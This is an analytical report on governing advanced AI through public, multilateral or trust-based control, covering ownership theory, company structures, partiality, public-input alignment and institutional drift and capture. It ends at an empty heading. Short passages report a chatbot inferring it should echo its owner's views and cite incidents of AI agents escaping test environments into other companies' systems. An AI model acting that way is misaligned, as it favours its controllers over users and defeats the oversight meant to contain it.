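# Governing advanced AI without private owners: public, multilateral and trust-based control

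## Ownership, control and the public interest

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026, private companies build and run nearly all of them, and the companies' leaders decide how the systems behave, who may use them and what they cost. Several of the companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Such a system would affect a great many people who own no shares in it and have no contract with its maker. For this reason, a range of proposals would put such systems under the control of governments, international bodies, or trusts and charities with a public purpose, rather than private owners.

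Most of these proposals respond to a worry about partiality, which means steering a shared system towards the interests of those who control it, at the expense of others it should serve. Removing the private owner seems the direct remedy. Whether it works depends partly on which powers the owner holds, because "ownership" covers several that lawyers and financiers routinely separate.

### The parts of ownership

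Residual control is the right to decide whatever law and contract have not already settled. Cash-flow rights are rights to the profits. An owner can usually also sell the asset and exclude others from using it.

In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the economist Hart (2017) argues that ownership is residual control. Real contracts are vague and omit things nobody foresaw, so someone must have the right to decide what they leave out, and that person is the owner. In his example, a power plant signs a long-term contract for coal with the mine next door. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract doesn't mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can keep supplying it or demand a high price for switching, because the plant has no good alternative nearby. Economists call this a hold-up. If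 the plant's owner had bought the mine beforehand, he could have ordered the cleaner coal and dismissed a manager who refused.

When a customer buys the mine that supplies it, the mine's manager has less reason to come up with new ideas. She used to act on them herself and keep the gains, but now she needs permission, and her boss may take a share. And if nobody can replace her, the purchase achieves little, because she can press her new employer for better terms just as she pressed her old customer. This last point applies fairly directly to AI. A state that took over a laboratory would own the machines and the software, but the researchers could still leave.

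Hart then replaces the power plant with an investor, whose claim to profits can be separate from control of the mine. An investor with a contractual share of the mine's future profit has little defence against a manager who pays herself a large salary or reinvests everything. Votes provide a defence, and they can be conditional. In the venture capital contracts that Hart discusses, investors often gain control if the firm's earnings or net worth fall below a set level, and give most of it up if the firm does very well.

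Governments, too, can hold cash-flow rights without control. In 2025 the US government converted $11.1 billion of chip subsidies into a stake of nearly 10% in the chipmaker Intel but took no board seats (Thubron 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*).

### Who decides? A fictional company

Suppose the founder of a company called Wexcombe AI owns 10% of its shares and outside investors own 90%. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. For every 100 shares, the founder has 100 votes and the investors have 90, so the founder has about 53% of the votes but a tenth of the profits. In general, if each of the founder's shares carries *k* votes, the founder has a majority when they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all shares, which here is one eleventh. Wexcombe rents its computing power from a cloud provider under a five-year contract. A state regulator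 can block any model that fails tests set by statute.

Wexcombe now finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in other people's software. The statute lists tests for help with biological weapons but none for hacking. The investors' agreement lets them veto a sale of the company but not a product. No rule covers this case, so the founder decides whether to release the model. The regulator could have refused a model that failed a listed test, but it cannot make Wexcombe release one. The legislature can add hacking to the list next year, which would reduce the founder's residual control.

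The founder's managers also set the price. Investors collect nine tenths of any profit but have little say in how it is made. The cloud provider may well have more influence than they do. If the release draws twice as many customers as the contract allowed for, Wexcombe needs more machines at once, and the provider can charge a great deal for them. As with the coal mine, a good part of what users pay may then go to a firm that owns no part of Wexcombe.

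Several parties can each shut down an AI model alone, because running it requires all of them to cooperate. The founder can order a shutdown, and so can the regulator if the statute includes emergency powers. The cloud provider can cut off service, lawfully or in breach of contract, and argue about it in court afterwards. Investors can refuse further funding, though this takes longer. A veto is therefore enough for a public body that only wants to prevent harm. If the body wants the system to provide something, such as service to poor countries at cost, it needs residual control or a contract good enough to substitute for it.

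If the founder's extra votes lapse when he sells his shares, he can sell his tenth of the profits but cannot transfer his control to the buyer.

### What there is to control

An AI system is also less of a single thing than a coal mine. At least five parts of it can be under separate control:

- Computing power: the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them. Developers need a great deal of it to train a frontier model and more to serve its users. It is physical, expensive and hard to hide, and it always stands on some state's territory.
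- Model weights: the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy, and enough computing power, can run it. Copying costs almost nothing, so an owner's right to exclude others lasts only as long as the file stays secret.
- Training objectives: the targets against which developers adjust the weights. Early in training the target is mostly to predict text. Later it includes ratings of the model's answers, often against written guidelines.
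- Access: who may use the system, in which countries, at what price and with which safeguards.
- The power to stop: to halt a training run, block a release or withdraw a running service.

Training objectives are the least visible of these forms of control. Whoever writes the guidelines shapes what the model will refuse and whose instructions it follows when two people want different things. A slight bias towards the developer's products or politics could be very hard for a user to notice, whereas a price rise or a ban is obvious to the person it affects. The power to stop a model works only while its weights are in known places. Although a court can return a seized coal mine to its owner, nobody can reliably recall weights that strangers have copied.

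### Who holds these powers in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, largely separates voting power from claims on profits. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, the co-founders' company receives a single share with 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits, and a trust that also has no claim on profits elects a majority of the directors. The trust fills four of the seven board seats, and holders of ordinary shares can outvote neither the founders nor the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its power may be weaker than this suggests, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

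The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, against $132 billion of cash and short-term investments. Less than $70 billion of the commitments falls due within a year, but their total size still makes Anthropic and its suppliers depend heavily on each other. Amazon and Google, which both sell Anthropic computing power, each held a stake in the company worth over $100 billion at the offer price.

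A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the operating company and can replace them at any time. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock rather than its 26% stake, and the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) ties control to holding that stock. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) concludes that the Foundation could therefore sell its entire equity stake and still control the board. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain.

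At other companies, founders keep control by more familiar means. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with those at Meta and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has long given its founders shares with ten votes each.

In June 2026, the US government held no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, but it exercised power over access to both companies' models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reports that the government ordered Anthropic to withdraw foreigners' access to its most advanced models on national security grounds, then lifted the order after Anthropic gave assurances about fixes. The article also reports that OpenAI delayed the wider launch of a model at the administration's request. Nationalization, in which a state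 takes over ownership and control of a company or industry, would go much further. Some analysts use "soft nationalization" to describe a gradual increase in state control through contracts, reviews, stakes and security rules, without full ownership.

Ownership became a political question in the same year, partly because of the sums involved. Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November, and each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth about $23 billion (Bond, 2026, *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*). But Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) describes a wider crisis of legitimacy, in which people worry about jobs, surveillance, concentrated wealth and the influence of unelected technology executives. He also points to states that do not want their defence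 and public services to rely entirely on private or foreign systems. By July, proposals ranged from a 5% US government stake in OpenAI to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a 50% public share with board seats (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*).

I think two complaints were running together in all this, one about who gets the money and one about who decides.

 A dividend from a passive stake would answer the complaint about money and leave every decision where it was.

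### The public interest

All the proposals promise to serve the public interest. A workable definition of this is the interests of everyone affected, weighed by a defensible procedure. "Everyone affected" includes people who never use the system, such as those whose work it replaces or whose bank is robbed with its help. A defensible procedure must at least let people who lose by a decision learn the reasons for it and challenge them before someone other than the decision-maker.

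OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of affected people alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic describes its duty as balancing stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those "materially affected" by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But the directors decide how much weight to give each of these. A board that gave returns 90% of the weight could claim to have struck a balance just as well as one that gave them 10%.

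Nearly every word of the definition is open to dispute. People can disagree about who counts as "everyone". The US government answers to voters who make up about 4% of the world's population, and even if it served them faithfully, it might look about as partial as a company to people in Lagos or Jakarta. Some philosophers would also include future generations or animals. People can also disagree about how interests should be "weighed". If Wexcombe releases its flaw-finding model, software firms can repair their products sooner, but hospitals with old computers become easier to attack. A rule that counts how many people gain or lose may favour release when a rule that looks at the worst losses does not. There is also a formal obstacle to combining people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can merge people's rankings into one consistent ranking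 while meeting four modest conditions: it must accept any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and make nobody a dictator.

Sceptics conclude that "the public interest" is just the name that winners give to the outcome of a bargain. Others object to defining it as the result of a fair procedure, because a fair procedure can still produce a wrong result. That is true, but the definition is practical because an observer can check whether an institution gives reasons and hears appeals without first settling what justice requires.

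### The families of proposals

The table sorts the main models by the parts of ownership, and a few of its terms need defining. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, here one that holds shares in AI companies. Public AI means AI systems or computing capacity that public bodies build and run for general use. Under weighted voting, members have unequal numbers of votes, usually based on how much they paid in.

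| Model | Who holds residual control | Who pays | Who gets the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ownership and operation | The state | Taxpayers | The treasury |
| Public shareholdings, often through a sovereign wealth fund | The company's existing controllers, unless the public shares carry enough votes | Private investors; the state too, if it buys its shares | Shareholders, including the public fund |
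| Public AI | The public body, until it publishes the weights; then also anyone with a copy | Taxpayers | Users, mainly as cheap or free access |
| International laboratory | Member states, through a joint council | Member states | Member states, mainly as shared results |
| Shared international ownership | The members, by weighted voting | The members, by investment | The members, by investment |
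| Control by a trust or charity | Directors whom the trustees or the charity choose | Private investors and customers | Shareholders, including the charity if it owns shares |
| Widely held private companies under regulation | Directors whom shareholders elect | Private investors and customers | Shareholders; governments through tax |

Hart's concern about investors also applies to the row on trusts and charities. Investors there cannot stop the directors from giving up profit for the sake of the mission, so by his reasoning they should hesitate to invest. Anthropic's investors showed little hesitation. According to The Tech Portal, the company first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then sold them at $83 and raised about $81 billion. Investors will evidently pay for cash-flow rights without control when they expect large enough profits. They may also have bet that the trust would never cost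 them much, and we cannot tell from the share price which explanation is right.

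## Whether removing the owner removes partiality

The case for taking powerful AI systems away from private owners rests on a short argument:

1. Whoever holds residual control over a system can steer it.
2. A private owner has interests that differ from the public's, and so has a motive to steer the system towards them.
3. If no private owner holds residual control, nobody has both the power to steer the system and a motive to do so.
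4. Therefore, a system without a private owner can serve everyone.

The last step also assumes that a system is partial only if somebody makes it so.

### The power to steer

Developers usually give a chatbot a system prompt, standing instructions that it receives before every conversation. Editing these instructions can change the chatbot's behaviour quickly and with very little effort, because it doesn't require a full update. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, now included an instruction to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media were biased.

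People with no authority to decide how a system behaves can also make it partial. In February 2025 Grok briefly blocked results saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for changing the prompt without approval. If that account is right, the employee steered the system in the owner's favour without the owner asking. Employees with such access would probably keep it if a state or a charity took over the company.

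### The owner's interests

Private owners have their own interests, but how much harm follows depends on what can be checked, whether through contracts or by customers. Hart illustrates this with prisons, drawing on work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. American governments' contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail, but leave largely open how guards use force and how well qualified they must be. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards, and prisoners and the public suffer the resulting violence. A government that owns the prison can forbid this. Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent, though he also expects their wardens to have more reason to develop better rehabilitation programmes.

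An AI company under a public contract could save money on safety tests that the contract doesn't list. Competition limits this where customers can see the loss of quality, which is why Hart and his co-authors favour private rubbish collection but not private police. Users of a chatbot notice slow or wrong answers and can switch to another company. They won't switch because of a slant they don't notice, and people who never use the system can't put pressure on the company by leaving. The owner's interests therefore do most harm in decisions that outsiders cannot observe.

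### Who decides when nobody owns the system

The theory of incomplete contracts conflicts with the claim that nobody would have both power and motive. Hart and Sanford Grossman set out the theory in a formal model in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended the model in 1990 to many assets and workers, and to joint and shared ownership. In these models residual control can move or be split, but it never disappears. If a state abolishes a company's shares, someone, such as a minister, a board or the head of the computing centre, will still decide any question the statute doesn't cover. Giving several people a veto prevents any one of them from steering the system alone, but they may deadlock, and then whoever keeps the machines running decides by default.

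In theory, a contract could make residual control irrelevant. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 how two parties could write a game into their contract that makes lying unprofitable. Suppose the manager of a coal mine claims that clean coal costs her $60 a tonne to produce, but the power plant that buys it believes the cost is $40. If the plant challenges her, she pays a large fine to a third party and then gets an offer of $50 a tonne. If her cost is really $40, she will accept the offer, which exposes the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If it is really $60, she will refuse, and the plant pays a fine for its false accusation. Since she can foresee this, she reports her true cost from the start, and it no longer matters who owns the mine. Hart knows of no real contract that works this way. The scheme would be harder still to apply to a public AI system, where millions of people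 have a stake and few can check each other's claims.

The new decision-makers would have motives too. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which managers enjoy "private benefits" from control, such as the satisfaction of pursuing a vision and the pay that comes with power, neither of which requires owning shares. A minister may want a larger budget, and an engineer may want the machines for the research he finds most interesting. Making the institution a nonprofit doesn't fully solve the problem, because a nonprofit can spend its savings on higher salaries, as Hart notes of prisons. At the extreme, people in office could use a powerful AI system to stay there.

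### A hospital or a weather service

Suppose a shared AI system has six spare hours of computing time tonight. A hospital wants to search for a drug combination that might help 40 patients with a resistant infection. The national weather service wants a more detailed forecast of a storm that may reach the coast by morning. Each job needs all six hours. The charter requires only that the system serve urgent public needs, so whoever holds residual control decides which job to run.

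A private owner would be tempted to favour the more profitable customer. If the hospital belongs to a chain that spends $30 million a year on the system, while the weather service pays only the cost of running it, the owner will probably see the hospital's request as more urgent.

A ministry would be tempted to consider which failure the public would blame it for. A missed storm may lead to a public inquiry and lost seats along the coast, while deaths on one hospital ward attract less attention. If the weather service belongs to the same ministry, its director can also call the minister, and the hospital's director probably can't.

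A trustee with no stake in either applicant might be tempted to protect herself. She could give each applicant three hours, which would look fair but help neither, or ask for legal advice that would arrive after the storm had passed. If she used to be a doctor, she may understand the hospital's request better than the other one and approve it in good faith.

Any of the three might still choose well. The hospital may have the better case tonight, so one decision in its favour is weak evidence about the owner's partiality. An auditor could learn more by asking the decision-makers to judge 100 old requests again with the applicants' names swapped. If the swap changed 30 decisions under the owner and five under the trustee, the trustee would be less partial, though not perfectly impartial.

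The best defence of the original argument is that partiality comes in degrees. A trustee on a fixed fee has much less to gain from a bad decision than a founder with shares worth billions. Removing the owner can therefore reduce partiality without eliminating it, at least until drift, capture or neglect sets in.

### Partiality that nobody intends

Even a decision-maker with no interests at all would struggle to serve everyone, because the public may have no single ranking of the options. For example, three citizens might each rank hospitals, weather forecasting and schools differently when deciding which the system should prioritize in the long run.

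| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hospitals | Weather | Schools |
| Ben | Weather | Schools | Hospitals |
| Carla | Schools | Hospitals | Weather |

Ana and Carla prefer hospitals to weather forecasting, Ana and Ben prefer weather forecasting to schools, and Ben and Carla prefer schools to hospitals. Each pair outvotes the third citizen, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each citizen's are consistent. Whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner. If the chair wants hospitals to win, she can put weather forecasting against schools first. Weather forecasting wins that vote and then loses to hospitals. If she started with hospitals against weather forecasting, schools would win.

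Arrow's theorem shows that every other rule, like majority voting, breaks at least one of his conditions. A points system, for example, always produces a consistent ranking, but the order of two options can depend on how people rank a third. If some voters move schools up or down their lists, hospitals and weather can swap places.

Arrow's theorem doesn't make every public decision arbitrary. A cycle needs at least three options, and none arises if everyone's views lie along one line, say from strict rules to loose ones, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The theorem also covers only rankings, which leave out how strongly people care. An OpenAI-funded team tried to capture this by letting people spread voting tokens across many statements, and OpenAI later asked people to rate criteria for a chatbot's answers from -10 to 10. Adding up such scores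 gives a consistent result, but it rewards exaggeration, and one person's 10 may reflect less concern than another's 4.

Training data can also favour some people without anyone intending it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose between four answers, most of them written to reflect different values. Someone struggling with a loss, for instance, may want an answer that affirms their faith or a secular one. The study also gave the prompts to 21 models from various developers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the side of secular values and individual self-expression, and they matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but a state laboratory that used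 similar data and methods would probably reproduce the pattern.

Asking more people to rate answers wouldn't correct this by itself, because they can choose only from what the model offers. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers in sets of four, and on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. When they asked a model directly for four answers with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) found that models from different regions also judged political figures differently, and that the same model's judgements could change with the language of the question.

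A system may also pursue aims that its controllers never chose. In July 2025, Willison asked xAI's new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestinians, and it searched for Musk's opinions first (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). xAI said the model had inferred that it should align with the company or Musk when someone asked what it thought (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). xAI then changed the prompt. The company had an obvious reason to deny ordering this, but if its explanation is true, the system favoured its owner without being told to.

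More serious failures involve systems that act against everyone's instructions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) mentions incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped test environments and gained access to other companies' internal systems. A public controller would need to prevent such behaviour just as a private one does, and a change of owner would not give it the skill to do so.

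### Rules that limit partiality

Conflict-of-interest rules target the simplest motives. They typically require officials to disclose their investments, sell some of them, and stay out of decisions that affect their own money or family. American federal law makes it a crime for most executive officials, but not the President or Vice-President, to take part in decisions that affect their financial interests. Under such rules, a minister with shares in the hospital chain would have to let someone else allocate tonight's computing time, but she can't withdraw from every decision that might affect her re-election.

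Trust law also requires a trustee who manages property for several beneficiaries to be impartial among them. The Maine Legislature's *Impartiality* provision defines this duty as acting impartially while "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". This doesn't always mean equal shares. CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter of a law textbook, describes a trust that supports the founder's daughter for life and then passes to the grandchildren. The trustee has to produce enough income for the daughter while preserving enough money for the grandchildren. Trustees of an AI system would face a similar choice between today's users, who want more computing time, and future users, who would benefit if some of it went to research.

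When beneficiaries disagree, trustees can ask a court to decide, or they can separate the beneficiaries' shares. Lorman's *Trust Administration in Illinois* describes a trustee who received conflicting instructions about a piece of land, refused to hand it to either party and took the dispute to court. The judges approved of this approach. The book also reports that in 2002 Delaware's Supreme Court accepted a trustee's decision to divide one trust for four children into separate trusts. A court would be too slow for tonight's storm, but the trustees of the AI system could have given the hospital and the weather service fixed monthly allowances of computing time and let them trade those allowances.

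The duty of impartiality has two weaknesses as a safeguard against partiality. First, the founder of a trust can tell the trustees to favour someone, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* section requires them to take such wishes into account. Second, a purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries, so no beneficiary can complain that the trustees favoured another.

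John Harsanyi and John Rawls proposed a more demanding test, which asks what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would turn out to be. Suppose the drug search would cut each of the 40 patients' risk of death from 10% to 5%, saving two lives on average. The forecast would cut the risk for each of two million coastal residents by one in 500,000, saving four. Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone should choose the best average outcome, which here means the forecast. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would protect whoever is worst off, which seems to favour the patients. He intended his principle for a society's basic institutions rather than a single night's allocation, but the same disagreement arises in both. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but they can still disagree about how to weigh a large risk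 to a few against a small risk to many.

A lottery also prevents favouritism. Tossing a coin between the hospital and the weather service would be impartial but would ignore need, so lotteries are more useful for choosing the people who make decisions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes how organisers of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies draw members at random from those who have agreed to take part. The members still have interests, but a minister cannot give the seats to her friends, and a company cannot know before the draw whom to lobby. The main weakness is that people who decline the invitation are left out, and quotas for age or education only partly correct for their absence.

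### Letting the public write the rules

Some researchers have tried to put these ideas into practice by asking the public how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project trained what they believed was the first language model to follow principles chosen this way. They used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge and revise its answers against a written list of principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 rules after removing duplicates, offensive statements and rules they considered irrelevant.

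To avoid a simple majority vote, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each rule by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A rule with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. A rule with 95% and 40% would score 0.38, however large the first group was. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public list contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

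About half the concepts on the two lists overlapped. The public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which list they used. The models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

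*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' support protects the smaller group, but a minority of 5% within either group has little influence on the result. The researchers also avoided Arrow's problem only by having people vote on each rule separately. They left the model to resolve conflicts between rules, so the public's constitution was incomplete, much as Hart's contracts are.

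For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank answers rather than write rules. Each person ranked four answers to at least five prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI decided which to adopt in an internal review, and nobody checked the final proposals with the participants.

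Many different rules can explain the same choices, so whoever selects the model that extracts rules from people's preferences influences those rules. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compared the principles that two language models extracted from one set of human preferences. One list emphasised understanding and relationships, while the other emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to say more. Both predicted people's choices about equally well.

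The choice of participants also matters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used a lottery with quotas to select a panel of 145 from 1,394 people, so that it roughly matched American adults on seven characteristics. They trained one model on the panel's preferences and another on everyone's. A third model compared their answers against the public constitution from 2023. In the largest experiment, the panel's model won about 62% of the comparisons, although it had only a tenth of the data. But no human judged the answers, and only 56 of the panel's members came from the American part of the dataset.

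Public input may be less reliable when people must divide something scarce, as with the hospital and the weather service. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, first had AI agents write policies on behalf of simulated people. The simulated people accepted the policies so readily that every discussion ended as early as the rules allowed. When the agents had to divide a budget between four priorities instead, they had real disagreements. Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, gave figures or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four other models. In a real process, people could therefore gain influence by using a better model or giving it more aggressive instructions.

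The researchers then let 746 Americans try three ways of taking part. On average, participants rated personally joining a discussion with AI agents 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent to represent them 6.9, and telling a single AI system their views and letting it write the policy 6.1. They considered sending an agent about as fair as taking part in person, but 80% were at least moderately worried that people might manipulate the process.

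None of these experiments obliged a developer to accept the public's decision. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consultation, which those in power can ignore, from participation that gives citizens some control. Using Denmark as an example, it proposes that a deliberative body regularly revise the rules for publicly built models. Several OpenAI grant teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, and regular revision would help with this problem.

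Where people still disagree on principle, the proposed Danish constitution would print the minority's version beside the main text. If the same group lost in every revision, outsiders could see it and investigate. Beltoft and colleagues admit that whoever designs the procedure makes choices about values before the public has authorised anyone to do so. They have tested the proposal only in a computer simulation, where the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. A government that adopted the proposal would still have to decide who appoints that body.

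## Drift, capture and neglect

A rule against partiality has to keep working for decades, under people who had no part in writing it. Over that time, an institution can fail in three main ways. Drift means that it gradually moves away from its founding purpose without an open decision to abandon it. Capture means that it comes to serve a particular group, outside or inside it, instead of the people its founders meant it to serve. Neglect means that it fails because it has too little money, attention or skill, or uses its powers too little, without anyone diverting it from its purpose.

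Drift, capture and neglect can look the same from outside. Ten states might found a shared AI service that promises free tutoring to every school, yet fifteen years later a third of the schools get none. The cause is drift if the managers moved computing time from schools to research a little each year, always for a sensible reason, and nobody ever voted to drop the promise. It is capture if a company that sells tutoring software persuaded the board to keep the free service out of the company's best markets. It is neglect if the states never paid for enough machines and the board never asked why schools were waiting. More money would fix the neglect but would not reduce the company's influence over the board.

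### Drift

Drift often starts with the people who carry out a mandate, because they have preferences of their own. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a study of American government agencies, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast conclude that legislators often can't restore the original policy after an agency departs from their instructions, even if they notice at once and haven't changed their own minds.

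For example, suppose the three largest members of the shared AI service can each veto a change to its rules. One wants to set aside 20% of the computing time for schools, another 50% and the third 80%, and each likes a policy less the further it is from its own figure. They agree on 50%, but the director quietly provides 35%. The member that wanted 20% prefers 35% to 50%, so it vetoes any attempt to restore the agreed share.

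If the director provides only 10%, all three members want a correction. But the member that wanted 20% will reject anything above 30%, because 30% is as far from 20% as 10% is. The new rule will therefore fall somewhere between 20% and 30%. Schools will get only about half of what the founders promised, even though everyone noticed the breach and agreed to correct it.

McCubbins and his co-authors think something similar happened to American air pollution law. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, courts read it as requiring the government to protect air that was already clean. Congress couldn't substantially undo the change because too many of the politicians whose consent it needed preferred the courts' version. Instead, in 1977 it gave the Environmental Protection Agency more elaborate procedures, which would make further surprises less likely. But the model covers only a single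 round, and an agency that expects to deal with the same politicians for years may behave better.

An agent can also stay faithful while the people giving it orders change. In a 1989 commentary, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed to this as a separate danger, which political scientists call coalitional drift. A new government may leave the charter's wording unchanged but appoint different directors, cut one programme's budget and read "every school" as "every school that can pay for its own connection".

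Small yearly risks of this kind add up. If an institution has a 3% chance each year of losing its purpose and can never regain it, the chance that it loses it within 25 years is about 53% (1 − 0.97^25). Cutting the yearly risk to 1% reduces this to about 22%. A chance of recovery can help just as much. If the yearly risk stays at 3% but an institution that has lost its purpose has a 10% chance each year of regaining it, the chance that it lacks its purpose after 25 years is also about 22%. Real risks are less regular, and probably jump when the founders retire or a lot of money arrives.

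Early signs of drift include exceptions that managers renew every year, new wording of the organization's purpose in annual reports, and a falling share of the budget spent on the work the founders named. An auditor can track that share without judging anyone's motives. If it falls from 60% to 40% in eight years and no minutes record a decision to reduce it, the members should ask for an explanation.

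The simplest remedy is a precise mandate, but founders can't be precise about things they don't yet understand, so McCubbins and colleagues emphasise procedure. An agency that must announce its plans, hear objections and publish its evidence has to move slowly and in public, which lets its overseers intervene before a new policy gains supporters. Overseers can also save effort by relying on "fire alarms", which give the intended beneficiaries an easy way to report a breach. Schools would notice missing tutors long before a ministry did, but their reports would help only if someone could punish or reverse the breach.

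### Capture

George Stigler's economic explanation of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) starts from the state's power to coerce, which an industry can use to raise its profits. Its central claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". It still became the standard reference for the idea.

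Suppose a cloud company wants to be the only supplier of computing power to the shared AI service. An exclusive contract would earn the company an extra $1 billion and cost each of the 300 million people in the member states $5 in tax. Of the $1.5 billion the public would lose, $500 million would be wasted because the company's data centres cost more to run than its rivals'. A referendum would probably reject the contract by a huge majority.

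But there is no referendum, and the company can spend $20 million on lobbying and still make 50 times as much if it succeeds. Its opponents could match that budget with about seven cents each, but collecting seven cents from someone costs more than seven cents. If their campaign succeeded, each of them would get the $5 back whether or not they had contributed. Mancur Olson had argued that small groups overcome this problem more easily than large ones. ProMarket (2021) describes how Stigler built on that argument, adding that most people wouldn't find out about such a loss because an hour spent reading the contract is worth more to them than $5.

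An industry may prefer rules that keep out competitors over a cash subsidy. Stigler's example is a quota on imported oil that cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but a subsidy would have attracted new refiners who wanted a share. For a shared AI service, the decisions most at risk of capture may therefore be technical ones, such as which chips its software supports or which safety certificate a supplier must hold.

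Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He found that in the early 1930s, American states set looser weight limits for lorries where railways competed less with lorries, which fits his theory. He also examined when states began to license 11 occupations, expecting larger and more urban occupations to get licences earlier. Only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". A later essay in ProMarket describes his claim about what happens "as a rule" as exaggerated.

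Large groups sometimes do organise. *Conclusion*, from a book on capture edited by Moss and Carpenter, describes research by Gunnar Trumbull, who found that consumers and other scattered groups organise far more often than the theory predicts, and that their legitimacy gives them influence. News coverage can also make up for a lack of organisation. In 1980, after the national media reported on contamination at Love Canal in New York State, Congress passed a law to clean up toxic waste sites despite fierce opposition from the chemical industry.

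The group that benefits may also work inside the institution. Researchers at the shared AI service could keep the best machines for themselves and give schools the old ones. This wouldn't involve lobbying or campaign money, and the researchers might sincerely believe their work mattered more.

### How to prove capture

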